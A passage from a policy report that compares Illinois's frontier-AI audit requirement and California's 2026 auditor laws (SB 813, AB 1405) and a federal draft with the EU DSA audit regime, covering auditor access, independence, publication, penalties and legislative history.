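Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of the rules accountants follow when they audit financial statements. Those rules require reasonable assurance, the same level of confidence as the DSA audit, so a court might conclude that an Illinois auditor has to reach it too. But the rules were written for financial statements, and accountants use separate standards when they report on compliance with a law. Neither set covers how to judge whether a company properly tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

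### Access, and the limits a developer may set

The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. This right should cover test results and internal records. The Act does not mention testing the model or interviewing staff, although an auditor could negotiate for both in its contract.

The developer may impose "security protocols" on the auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and keep them confidential, and it may restrict copying, removing or retaining documents and taking notes.

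Some limits are reasonable, because a leaked record of how testers got around a model's safeguards could help an attacker. But auditing standards normally require auditors to keep enough evidence for another experienced auditor to understand their work, which is difficult without notes or copies. The legislature evidently expected auditors to keep some records, since it exempted their notes and work papers from the state's public records law if officials obtain them. The Act does not resolve the conflict between the two rules, so the outcome will probably depend on the contract.

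The auditor also has no protected way to warn the state, because whistleblower protection covers only the developer's employees who work on safety incident risks.

### The report and its publication

The report must contain seven things:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and the reasons for it, and any recommendations for improvement;
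- an in-depth review of internal controls, covering the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" who oversee compliance;
- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people had;
- the audit's methodology and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

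The methodology will be very important to readers because auditors' access could vary widely. A finding of compliance is more credible if the auditor examined raw test results than if it read only the company's summaries.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. By the same deadline, it must send the redacted copy to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the law. The developer may redact for the same four reasons that justify security protocols, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what it removed.

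Officials have no express right to the full report. If they ask for it, the developer may give them a copy with the permitted redactions. The following year's auditor can check whether the developer published the report properly, because the publication and redaction rules are also in Section 10. Similarly, under the DSA, each year's auditor checks whether the previous year's audit duties were met.

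### Penalties

A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company with annual revenue just over $500 million, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of revenue, while the DSA's 6% maximum would be about $30 million. New York's original bill would also have been much tougher on the largest developers, because its penalties rose with spending on computing power.

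The Act penalizes only developers, so an auditor faces no penalty under it, even for lying in a report. Clients or the state might be able to sue a dishonest auditor under other laws.

### A developer that passes $500 million in 2028

Suppose Cedar, an independent company that has already trained a frontier model, has revenue of $400 million in 2027 and $650 million in 2028. Because Illinois counts revenue from "the preceding calendar year", Cedar does not become a large frontier developer as soon as its 2028 revenue passes $500 million.

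| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| During 2028 | Cedar is not yet a large frontier developer, because its 2027 revenue was too low |
| 1 January 2029 | Cedar qualifies. It must have a framework on its website and a disclosure statement filed with the state |
| 1 April 2029 | The audit duty begins, 90 days after Cedar first qualified |
| 30 September 2029 | In this example, the auditor delivers its report |
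| 30 October 2029 | Last day for Cedar to publish the summary and redacted report, and to send the redacted report to the state |

From January 2029, Cedar's transparency report for each new model must also summarize the company's risk assessments and any work by outside evaluators. The 90-day delay applies only to the audit, so Cedar should write its framework during 2028 rather than wait for its final revenue figures.

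The September date is an assumption, because the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. It requires Cedar to hire an auditor "annually", and the 30-day period starts only when the report arrives, so a slow audit could delay publication for many months. DSA auditors, by contrast, must finish their first report within a year of the start of the audited period.

If Cedar's revenue falls to $450 million in 2029, it stops being a large frontier developer on 1 January 2030. If the auditor delivered its report in mid-December, Cedar might argue that it no longer has to publish the report, and the Act does not settle whether it does.

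The audit duty applies from 1 January 2028 to companies that earned more than $500 million in 2026. For a company that first exceeds that amount in 2027, the 90 days end on 31 March 2028.

### Descent from the New York and California bills

In February 2026, state senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced an earlier bill, SB 3312, also called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Its official synopsis covers a framework, incident reports and a public computing cluster, but not an audit. In May she put a new version into SB 315, which began in January 2025 as a bill on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

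The audit clause appeared in the first *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May. It took its final form in a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May. The table compares both with the two earlier bills.

| | SB 1047, 2024 | RAISE Act as introduced, 2025 | Illinois, 11 May 2026 | Illinois, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after enactment or after the developer qualifies, if later | 1 January 2027, or 90 days after the developer qualifies, if later | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer qualifies, if later |
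| Standard | "best practices for auditors", and state rules | "best practices" | "best practices" | "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" |
| Access | "unredacted materials as necessary" | Unredacted materials "as necessary" | "unredacted materials as necessary" | "all materials reasonably necessary", with security limits |
| Report | Four parts | The same four parts | The same four parts | Seven parts |
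| Conflicts of interest | Left to state rules | No specific rules | No specific rules | No mutual financial interest; no result-dependent fees |
| Officials' access to the report | Full report on request | Full report on request | Full report on request, except for redactions required by federal law | Redacted report |

The 11 May clause is almost a copy of the one in California's SB 1047. Both required an assessment of the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" and recommendations on how to "improve its policies and processes for ensuring compliance". SB 315 as enacted contains both phrases.

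Illinois probably took the clause from New York's version rather than directly from California's. The 90-day delay for newly qualifying developers is in the New York bill but not in SB 1047. Illinois also lets the developer publish the report with "appropriate redactions" but does not define the term. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defined it to cover redactions to a safety protocol "or audit report".

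The passage on senior personnel is also left over from earlier bills. New York's original RAISE Act required developers to name senior people responsible for compliance, and SB 1047 had a similar rule, so the auditor's assessment of their "designation" referred to an existing duty. SB 315 doesn't expressly require developers to name anyone. It has only a general requirement to describe internal governance in the framework, but the auditor must still assess the designation.

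Some changes in the second Illinois amendment, of 19 May, resemble the audit clause dropped from California's SB 53. That clause also required an assessment of whether the developer had "substantially complied", gave the auditor access to materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, and required technical expertise in model safety. The bans on mutual financial interests and result-dependent fees also appear in the bill that Senator Gounardes introduced in New York on 15 May. The drafters may have shared text or advisers, but the dates alone don't show who wrote the rules first.

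The wording is strong evidence that the Illinois audit derives from American bills. Reporters could describe the Act as modelled on the California and New York laws, even though neither contains an audit, because its basic structure came from those laws. The audit came from clauses that the two states had rejected.

### Why the audit passed in Illinois

*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) reports that the Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 22 May, though Digital Policy Alert dates the vote to 21 May. Capitol News Illinois reported that the House vote was unanimous, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan.

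The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, spoke of protection against "the most catastrophic risks" of advanced AI. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Edly-Allen called for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". In *Welch, House Democrats Deliver Nation-Leading AI Accountability Law*, House Speaker Emanuel Chris Welch said he did not want Illinois to become "a 21st century Wild West". Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation. These general reasons for regulating frontier AI would have supported a law without an audit equally well.

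The governor's attitude is a more likely explanation. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and his office took part in the negotiations that preceded the removal of SB 53's audit. After the legislature approved SB 315, Pritzker said he planned to sign it. Opponents also had little time to organise against the bill, because the Senate voted only ten or eleven days after the first version of the audit clause appeared.

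The drafters also made concessions between 11 and 19 May. They delayed the first audits by a year, allowed security limits on auditors and reduced officials' access to the report. They replaced "any identified instances of noncompliance" with "material deviations", so an auditor can leave out minor breaches. These changes address common industry concerns about secrecy and preparation time, but the amendments do not record who asked for them. The drafters added the stricter rules on competence and conflicts of interest in the same week, so the second version guarded better against auditors beholden to developers but required less disclosure from developers.

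Developers had another reason to accept the Act. California and New York had already adopted most of its other requirements, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this shared framework the "same core regulatory template". A company preparing to comply in those states could reuse much of that work in Illinois. The Act also makes regulating frontier models an exclusive state power, so Chicago cannot impose separate rules on developers.

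### Whether auditors will be ready

Critics of the California audit had argued that the market was immature and lacked standards. Illinois allows just under 18 months between the signing and the first audits to solve these problems, compared with the four years planned in SB 53. SB 1047 would also have had an agency write audit standards, but the Illinois law gives no agency that task.

The competence rule may make the shortage worse at first. Few audit firms have experience with specialists in frontier model safety, and the specialists' organisations may have little experience of auditing internal controls. Joint teams are the obvious solution, but developers already use only a few evaluators, and an evaluator that has tested a company's model would have to consider whether it can independently audit the framework that called for the test.

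Cooley points out that these audits, unlike many financial or privacy audits, require complex judgements about catastrophic risk and whether safeguards work. The concern is fair, but an auditor can avoid some of those judgements by checking only whether the company did what it promised. The public would then learn less about the danger.

Cooley also warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and be used as evidence in lawsuits. This largely benefits the public, because the Attorney General would otherwise have little chance of discovering a skipped safety test. But the risk gives developers a reason to press for cautious wording and broad redactions. Cooley advises them to review the role of legal privilege, the rule that protects certain communications with lawyers. The Act does not address how privilege affects the auditor's access, so disputes are likely.

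### Federal rules must include an audit

Section 17 lets a developer comply with the Illinois Act by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document. The state agency must first designate the federal rules on its website, and the developer must declare that it intends to use them. The developer then counts as complying with the Act to the extent that it follows the federal rules, and breaking them violates the Act.

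The federal rules must require incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to that in Illinois, and must aim to detect or reduce catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways. They must also require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, under requirements substantially equivalent to Illinois's or stricter. The 11 May draft had no audit condition, but it let a developer use federal rules to satisfy only the section on incident reporting, so the developer would still have needed an audit under the Act. The 19 May amendment extended the option to the whole Act and added the audit condition.

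The condition is broader than the Illinois audit in one respect, because a federal auditor would have to examine incident reporting, while the Illinois audit covers only Section 10. A federal law that simply copied Section 10(d) might therefore not meet the condition. The clause also can't protect the audit from Congress, which could override state AI laws whether or not it created its own audit.

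### A likeness to the DSA, without proof of borrowing

The Illinois audit is the requirement in the enacted American laws that most resembles the DSA audit. In both, the company chooses and pays an auditor every year, and the auditor needs no license. The company may not make the fee depend on the result, and it must publish the audit report with only those redactions it can justify. Some of the items added to the audit report on 19 May have counterparts in Article 37 of the DSA, which requires a declaration of interests and a description of the method. But these items are common in professional auditing, and Illinois words them differently.

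The main differences concern the parts of the DSA audit that are harder to explain without European law:

- Graded opinion. An Illinois auditor must decide whether the developer has substantially complied, but does not grade each duty or give an overall opinion based on the worst result.
- Rotation. The same firm may audit a developer indefinitely, whereas the DSA sets a limit of ten consecutive years.
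- Other services. Illinois has no equivalent of the DSA's 12-month bans on related consultancy before and after the audit.
- Reply to recommendations. The developer may ignore them. The auditor must explain the reasons for past deviations, but the company need not say what it will change.
- Official method. The Commission wrote detailed rules for DSA auditors, whereas Illinois refers to general professional standards.

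Cooley's July 2026 commentary describes the Illinois audit as "mirroring a trend" in laws such as the DSA and a South Carolina law on the design of online services for children. It also compares the Act with the EU AI Act and Vietnam's AI law. Cooley sees a shift from company-written documents to outside checks in all of these laws.

Cooley does not claim that the Illinois drafters used the DSA. Lawyers who know several audit regimes can notice a pattern after a law has passed, even if its drafters knew only one. The comparison with Vietnam shows how broad the pattern is, since an interest in independent review is enough to fit it. Cooley also advises companies on outside audits, so it has a commercial reason to present them as a growing trend.

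The Act and the two May amendments do not mention the DSA, and their wording has a clear American source. The closest structural match to the DSA is the ban on fees that depend on the audit's result. That ban could equally come from financial auditing, and the reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" makes this origin more likely.

| Feature | Illinois, as enacted | Compared with Article 37 |
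|---|---|---|
| Who hires and pays | The developer; no licence | Kept |
| What is audited | The duties in Section 10, including the developer's own framework | Changed: the company writes much of the standard |
| Independence | No mutual financial interest or result-dependent fees; no 12-month rule or ten-year limit | Partly kept |
| Access | Materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security limits; no express right to test models or question staff | Changed: narrower |
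| Method and assurance | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices; no stated level of assurance | Changed |
| Form of the verdict | Whether the developer has substantially complied; no grades | Changed |
| Duty to respond | None | Absent |
| Publication | Summary and redacted report within 30 days of receipt | Kept, with a shorter deadline |
| Sanctions | Developer: up to $1 million, then $3 million; auditor: none | Changed: much lower |

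## Approved and registered verifiers: California's 2026 laws and federal proposals

On 9 September 2026, about two months after Illinois enacted its audit law, Governor Newsom of California signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, a state agency will approve expert assessors called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under AB 1405, the same agency will keep a public register of AI auditors. Neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, so the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Illinois does require an audit, but it has no public body to approve the auditors.

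### SB 813: state approval for verifiers

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how a company, university or non-profit can become an IVO. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider existing standards and best practices, including those of government bodies, international auditing organisations and AI companies, but does not have to write its own AI safety standards. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. Developers will therefore help choose the standards that IVOs apply to them. Involving competitors limits any one company's influence, but they may all prefer lenient standards.

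Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge that company market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. SB 813 does not limit how many years an IVO may work for the same client.

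The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or withdrawing approval, and must consider failings such as misleading audit reports, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity matters because an IVO may hold detailed notes on how to defeat a model's safeguards.

Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year, but only about itself. It summarises its standards and methods and discloses changes to its application details and any governance policies or funding that affect its independence. It need not name the companies it assessed or describe what it found, so legislators might not learn from the report that an IVO has found a dangerous model.

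#### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 expressly allows developers to release a model without review by an IVO or any other auditor. They might still want an audit to use as evidence in a lawsuit.

Suppose criminals use a model built by a company called Elm to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues, and Elm points to a favourable IVO audit from the previous year. If the IVO followed a standard "identified under" SB 813, the audit is relevant but does not decide the case, so the hospital can still argue that Elm was careless. If Elm had never hired an IVO, the hospital could not win merely by showing that Elm had failed to meet one of those standards.

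The parties might argue about which standards count. The agency must publish its criteria for approving IVOs, but SB 813 does not clearly require it to publish a list of standards for AI systems. The hospital might also obtain the audit report and use any criticism in it against Elm. That risk gives a company with weak safeguards a reason not to commission an audit.

### How SB 813 lost its certificates and its commission

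SB 813 began in 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Its author, state senator Jerry McNerney, then replaced the text with a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. The bill changed several more times before it passed.

| Version | Who would approve the verifiers | What the scheme would do |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version, 2025 | The Attorney General, for renewable three-year terms | Certification would give a developer a defence against claims for injury or property damage |
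| Later version, 2025 | The Attorney General | Certification would create a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new AI Standards and Safety Commission | IVOs would carry out risk-mitigation plans that the commission had received with their applications |
| June 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | IVOs would judge whether AI systems went well beyond the legal minimum |
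| As signed, September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | IVOs would assess risks, and courts could consider certain audits as evidence |

Under the first AI version, Elm could have defeated the hospital's claim with a certificate. Under the second, the court would have assumed that Elm had taken reasonable care unless the hospital proved otherwise. Either version would have given developers a much stronger incentive to hire a verifier than the final law does, but would also have made a careless certificate more harmful, because an injured person might have lost a good claim. Both versions allowed the verifier to withdraw the certificate of a model that no longer met its requirements.

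The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the organisation behind the January version, which dropped the legal protection. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), McNerney proposed two tiers of standards in June. Ordinary auditors would apply a minimum compliance standard, and IVOs, which the committee called "super-auditors", would apply an advanced safety standard. An IVO would have qualified only if it could verify that a system's level of risk was appropriate for its purpose and the people it might affect.

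Legislators removed the commission and both tiers before the final votes. Under the final criteria, an IVO must be able to assess risks and explain how it measures them, but it need not be able to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Legislators also redefined a covered AI audit, which now assesses the company's internal controls instead of whether a system meets minimum safety requirements. These changes move the bill further from external model evaluation. The Senate first passed the bill 31 to 7, and according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), it approved the Assembly's amendments 37 to 0.

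### AB 1405: a register for auditors

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone not on the state's register from selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit". Registering is much easier than becoming an IVO, and the law requires no examination. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor pays an annual fee and submits its contact details, any accreditations, a list of the California laws it works under, and a description of its procedures. The agency publishes this information with a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

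A registered auditor must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Its report goes to the client and must explain:

- the scope, results and supporting evidence;
- possible remedies for each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the client has followed its own safety standards, if these are within the scope;
- anything the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in evidence or access.

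The last item addresses a problem with the Illinois audit, where access could vary widely between contracts. But AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish an audit's findings, while an Illinois developer must publish at least a high-level summary of them.

#### Conduct and independence

An auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial, business or employment relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also may not evaluate a system or control that it materially helped to design or operate. This rule would stop a consultancy from auditing a safety framework that it wrote for a developer, a practice that Illinois may allow. Anyone who had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the client must wait 12 months before auditing it.

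AB 1405 does not expressly ban fees that depend on the result, although such a fee could easily count as an interest that impairs independence. Earlier versions of the bill had stricter rules on changing jobs. The version examined in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, individual auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, but they may start one the day after it ends.

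Licensed accountants can meet AB 1405's rules on independence and report contents by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken AB 1405, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. Other auditors who break it risk removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General, after notice and a chance to correct the problem. AB 1405 sets no fine of its own.

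The public can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency must keep these reports for as long as the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards. It does not have to publish them, so companies might not learn of complaints against an auditor before hiring it.

#### Which audits count

When Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in February 2025, it covered only audits that a state statute required an independent third party to conduct (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025)). That definition would not have covered audits of frontier developers, because SB 53 lost its audit requirement. The final definition covers any audit of internal controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law", even if no law requires the audit.

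This makes the register relevant to frontier developers. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework. If the developer voluntarily hires a firm to check whether its controls ensure that it follows the framework, the firm is doing a covered audit and must register. A laboratory that only tests whether a model can design a pathogen is probably not doing a covered audit, since it examines the model rather than the developer's controls. Tests of safeguards that the developer has promised in its framework are harder to classify.

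An Illinois audit might also count. A developer will probably use much the same framework in both states, so the auditor may be checking controls that California law also requires. The definition could include a company's own compliance staff, because the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit. Legislators probably did not intend this, since the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system for a third party. The agency could clarify this in regulations.

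California now also requires independent child safety audits for companion chatbots under SB 1119, signed on 10 September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). These audits would apply to a frontier developer only if it operated such a chatbot, and they would not cover catastrophic risk.

#### The governor speeds up the work

On 18 September Newsom signed an executive order that brought some of the two laws' deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). An order can make an agency work faster, but AB 1405 sets the date from which unregistered auditors break the law. The order raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies. IVOs would then have far better access than under SB 813, which does not entitle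 them to any. The order also convenes an expert group to recommend how to strengthen California's AI safety laws.

### The dispute over standards

Bauer-Kahan compared AI audits with financial audits, which she said improve transparency and reduce risks in capital markets. The comparison supports her case for rules on auditors' independence. But listed companies have to publish audited accounts, and their auditors apply detailed, settled standards. AB 1405 neither requires audits nor sets such standards, so the comparison is a better argument for a mandatory audit than for a register.

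The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations opposed AB 1405 in 2025. In a letter that the Assembly committee quotes, they called the AI auditing sector "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and resources. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials and face consequences for misconduct. The committee took this as a reason to pass the bills, because the groups objected to the lack of rules rather than to auditing itself.

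The final laws address only part of this objection. They set rules of conduct for auditors and provide a way to remove bad ones, but rely on whatever standards the industry and standards bodies have produced. The committee's 2025 analysis of AB 1405 noted that AI auditing firms already existed, largely because New York City requires audits of automated hiring tools. Those firms know how to test for discrimination, but that experience does little to prepare them to judge whether a developer has controlled the risk of a cyberattack. The analysis also cited a survey by KPMG, which itself sells audits. In it, 91% of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI use.

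The Chamber also objected to SB 813's planned commission. It argued that seven people could not have the expertise to set standards for medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure. Removing the commission met the concern about expertise. TechNet, another trade association, warned that different schemes in Ohio, Connecticut and California could give companies conflicting best practices.

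The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Registration fees can cover these costs, but high fees could keep out the small specialist groups that know most about evaluating models.

#### Whether a voluntary scheme is enough

In EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, the two legislators compared SB 813 with successful standards in other industries, including the LEED label for green buildings. Such a label works when customers value it enough to reward companies that earn it. The hospital in the example is not Elm's customer, and the criminals who attacked it would not have chosen a safer model. Companies that expect a bad result can also avoid an audit.

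KultureGeek's *Californie : deux nouvelles lois sur l'IA renforcent les audits et la sécurité* lists both Anthropic and OpenAI as supporters of the two bills. In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that qualified third parties should have to test the most powerful models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and that government should be able to block or reverse an unsafe release.

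Anthropic's accompanying proposal includes several measures that SB 813 does not. It would give an independent evaluator access to the developer's unredacted risk report and most capable models. The evaluator would publish its own review and could say whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding, so that evaluators would not depend on one developer for their income.

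OpenAI called California's laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer Congress to require independent technical assessments, CIO Dive reported. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told the same outlet that the laws were a first step towards an ecosystem with more required or expected audits. Her view fits the design of the laws, because a state that already has a register and approved verifiers can add an audit duty more easily. For now, California has no guarantee that developers will hire the verifiers. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described SB 813 as a "voluntary flexible framework" in its announcement, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

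### The Great American AI Act: licensed verifiers and compulsory audits

In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Legislators circulate discussion drafts for comment before introducing a bill, so this one imposes no duties.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs. It would set their qualifications, standards of practice and conflict-of-interest rules, and could suspend or revoke their licences. Large frontier developers would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year.

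The IVO would verify whether the developer complied with the Act and assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. The adequacy assessment goes well beyond the Illinois audit, which a developer with a weak framework can pass. It brings the draft closer to the DSA, whose auditors must consider whether a platform's measures against systemic risks are effective.

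Developers would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted materials, records and staff. The IVO's results would go to the Center, which could refer problems to the Attorney General or another federal agency. The Center would periodically publish aggregated summaries of the findings, which would reveal much less about individual developers than a published DSA audit does.

### The White House accord: an auditor without a legal duty

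On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mondaq contrasts this preference for self-regulation with the laws Newsom was then considering.

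The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the government cannot fine a company for breaking it by failing to hire an auditor. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026), and said he would name someone to oversee it.

The accord could still create work for California's registered auditors. An external auditor that checks a company's safety controls may well be checking controls that SB 53 also requires. From 2029 that would be a covered audit, and the auditor would be legally required to register in California even though the company's promise to the president would be voluntary.

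### Licensing, registration and the DSA

Under the DSA, the platform must check that its auditor is independent and competent, and the Commission can treat a bad choice as the platform's infringement. AB 1405 places the duty on the auditor, who breaks the law by working unregistered or with a serious conflict of interest. Under SB 813, a public agency examines the verifier's competence in advance. The federal draft would make this examination a condition of doing the compulsory audits.

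Government approval of auditors makes it harder for a developer to hire an unqualified friend as its auditor, but does not by itself make audits demanding. The accounting firms that Holznagel criticised for their first DSA reports already held licences for financial auditing. A regulator would also have to read the audits and discipline firms for poor work. The federal draft provides for this most clearly, because the Center would receive every result. Under AB 1405, the agency normally investigates only after someone reports misconduct, and few people outside the client will have seen the audit report.

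Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 mentions the DSA. The Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis of SB 813 does not mention it either, but discusses Illinois, the federal draft and earlier California bills. The Senate's 2025 analysis of AB 1405 relies on a 2024 report in which the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended certifying AI auditors. The sources that legislators named are American, and they explain the bills' use of state approval better than the DSA could, because Article 37 does not provide for licensing auditors.

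The provision closest to the DSA was in the 2025 version of AB 1405, which had a 12-month employment ban before and after an audit. Article 37 of the DSA also covers the 12 months before and after an audit, but it restricts consultancy and other non-audit services. Legislators described the AB 1405 rule as a limit on people moving between auditors and clients, a familiar concern in financial auditing. They later dropped the second half of the ban. SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing "professional and regulatory" audit standards where practicable. The Commission's rules for DSA audits would fit that description, so the agency could still borrow from them.

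### The nine features in the two California laws

| Feature | SB 813 | AB 1405 | Compared with Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hires and pays | The developer may hire a state-approved IVO | The client hires a registered auditor | Changed: the state approves or registers the auditor, but neither law requires an audit |
| What is audited | The risks of an AI system or model | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Changed in SB 813; partly kept in AB 1405 |
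| Independence | No control by the client and no result-dependent fees | No impairing interests, no review of the auditor's own work, and a 12-month wait for the client's former staff | Partly kept: no ten-year limit in either law |
| Access | No right of access | No right of access, but the report must disclose material gaps | Absent from both |
| Method and assurance | The IVO proposes its methods, which the agency considers; no required level of assurance | Recognised industry standards, where available; no required level of assurance | Changed in both |
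| Form of the verdict | None prescribed | Results, deficiencies and limitations; no grade | Absent from SB 813; changed in AB 1405 |
| Duty to respond | None | None, though the auditor must suggest remedies where appropriate | Absent from both |
| Publication | The IVO reports on itself to the agency and legislature | A public register; the audit report goes to the client | Absent from both for audit findings |
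| Sanctions | Suspension or loss of approval for the IVO | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General; the Board of Accountancy handles accountants | Changed: both laws penalise the auditor rather than the developer |
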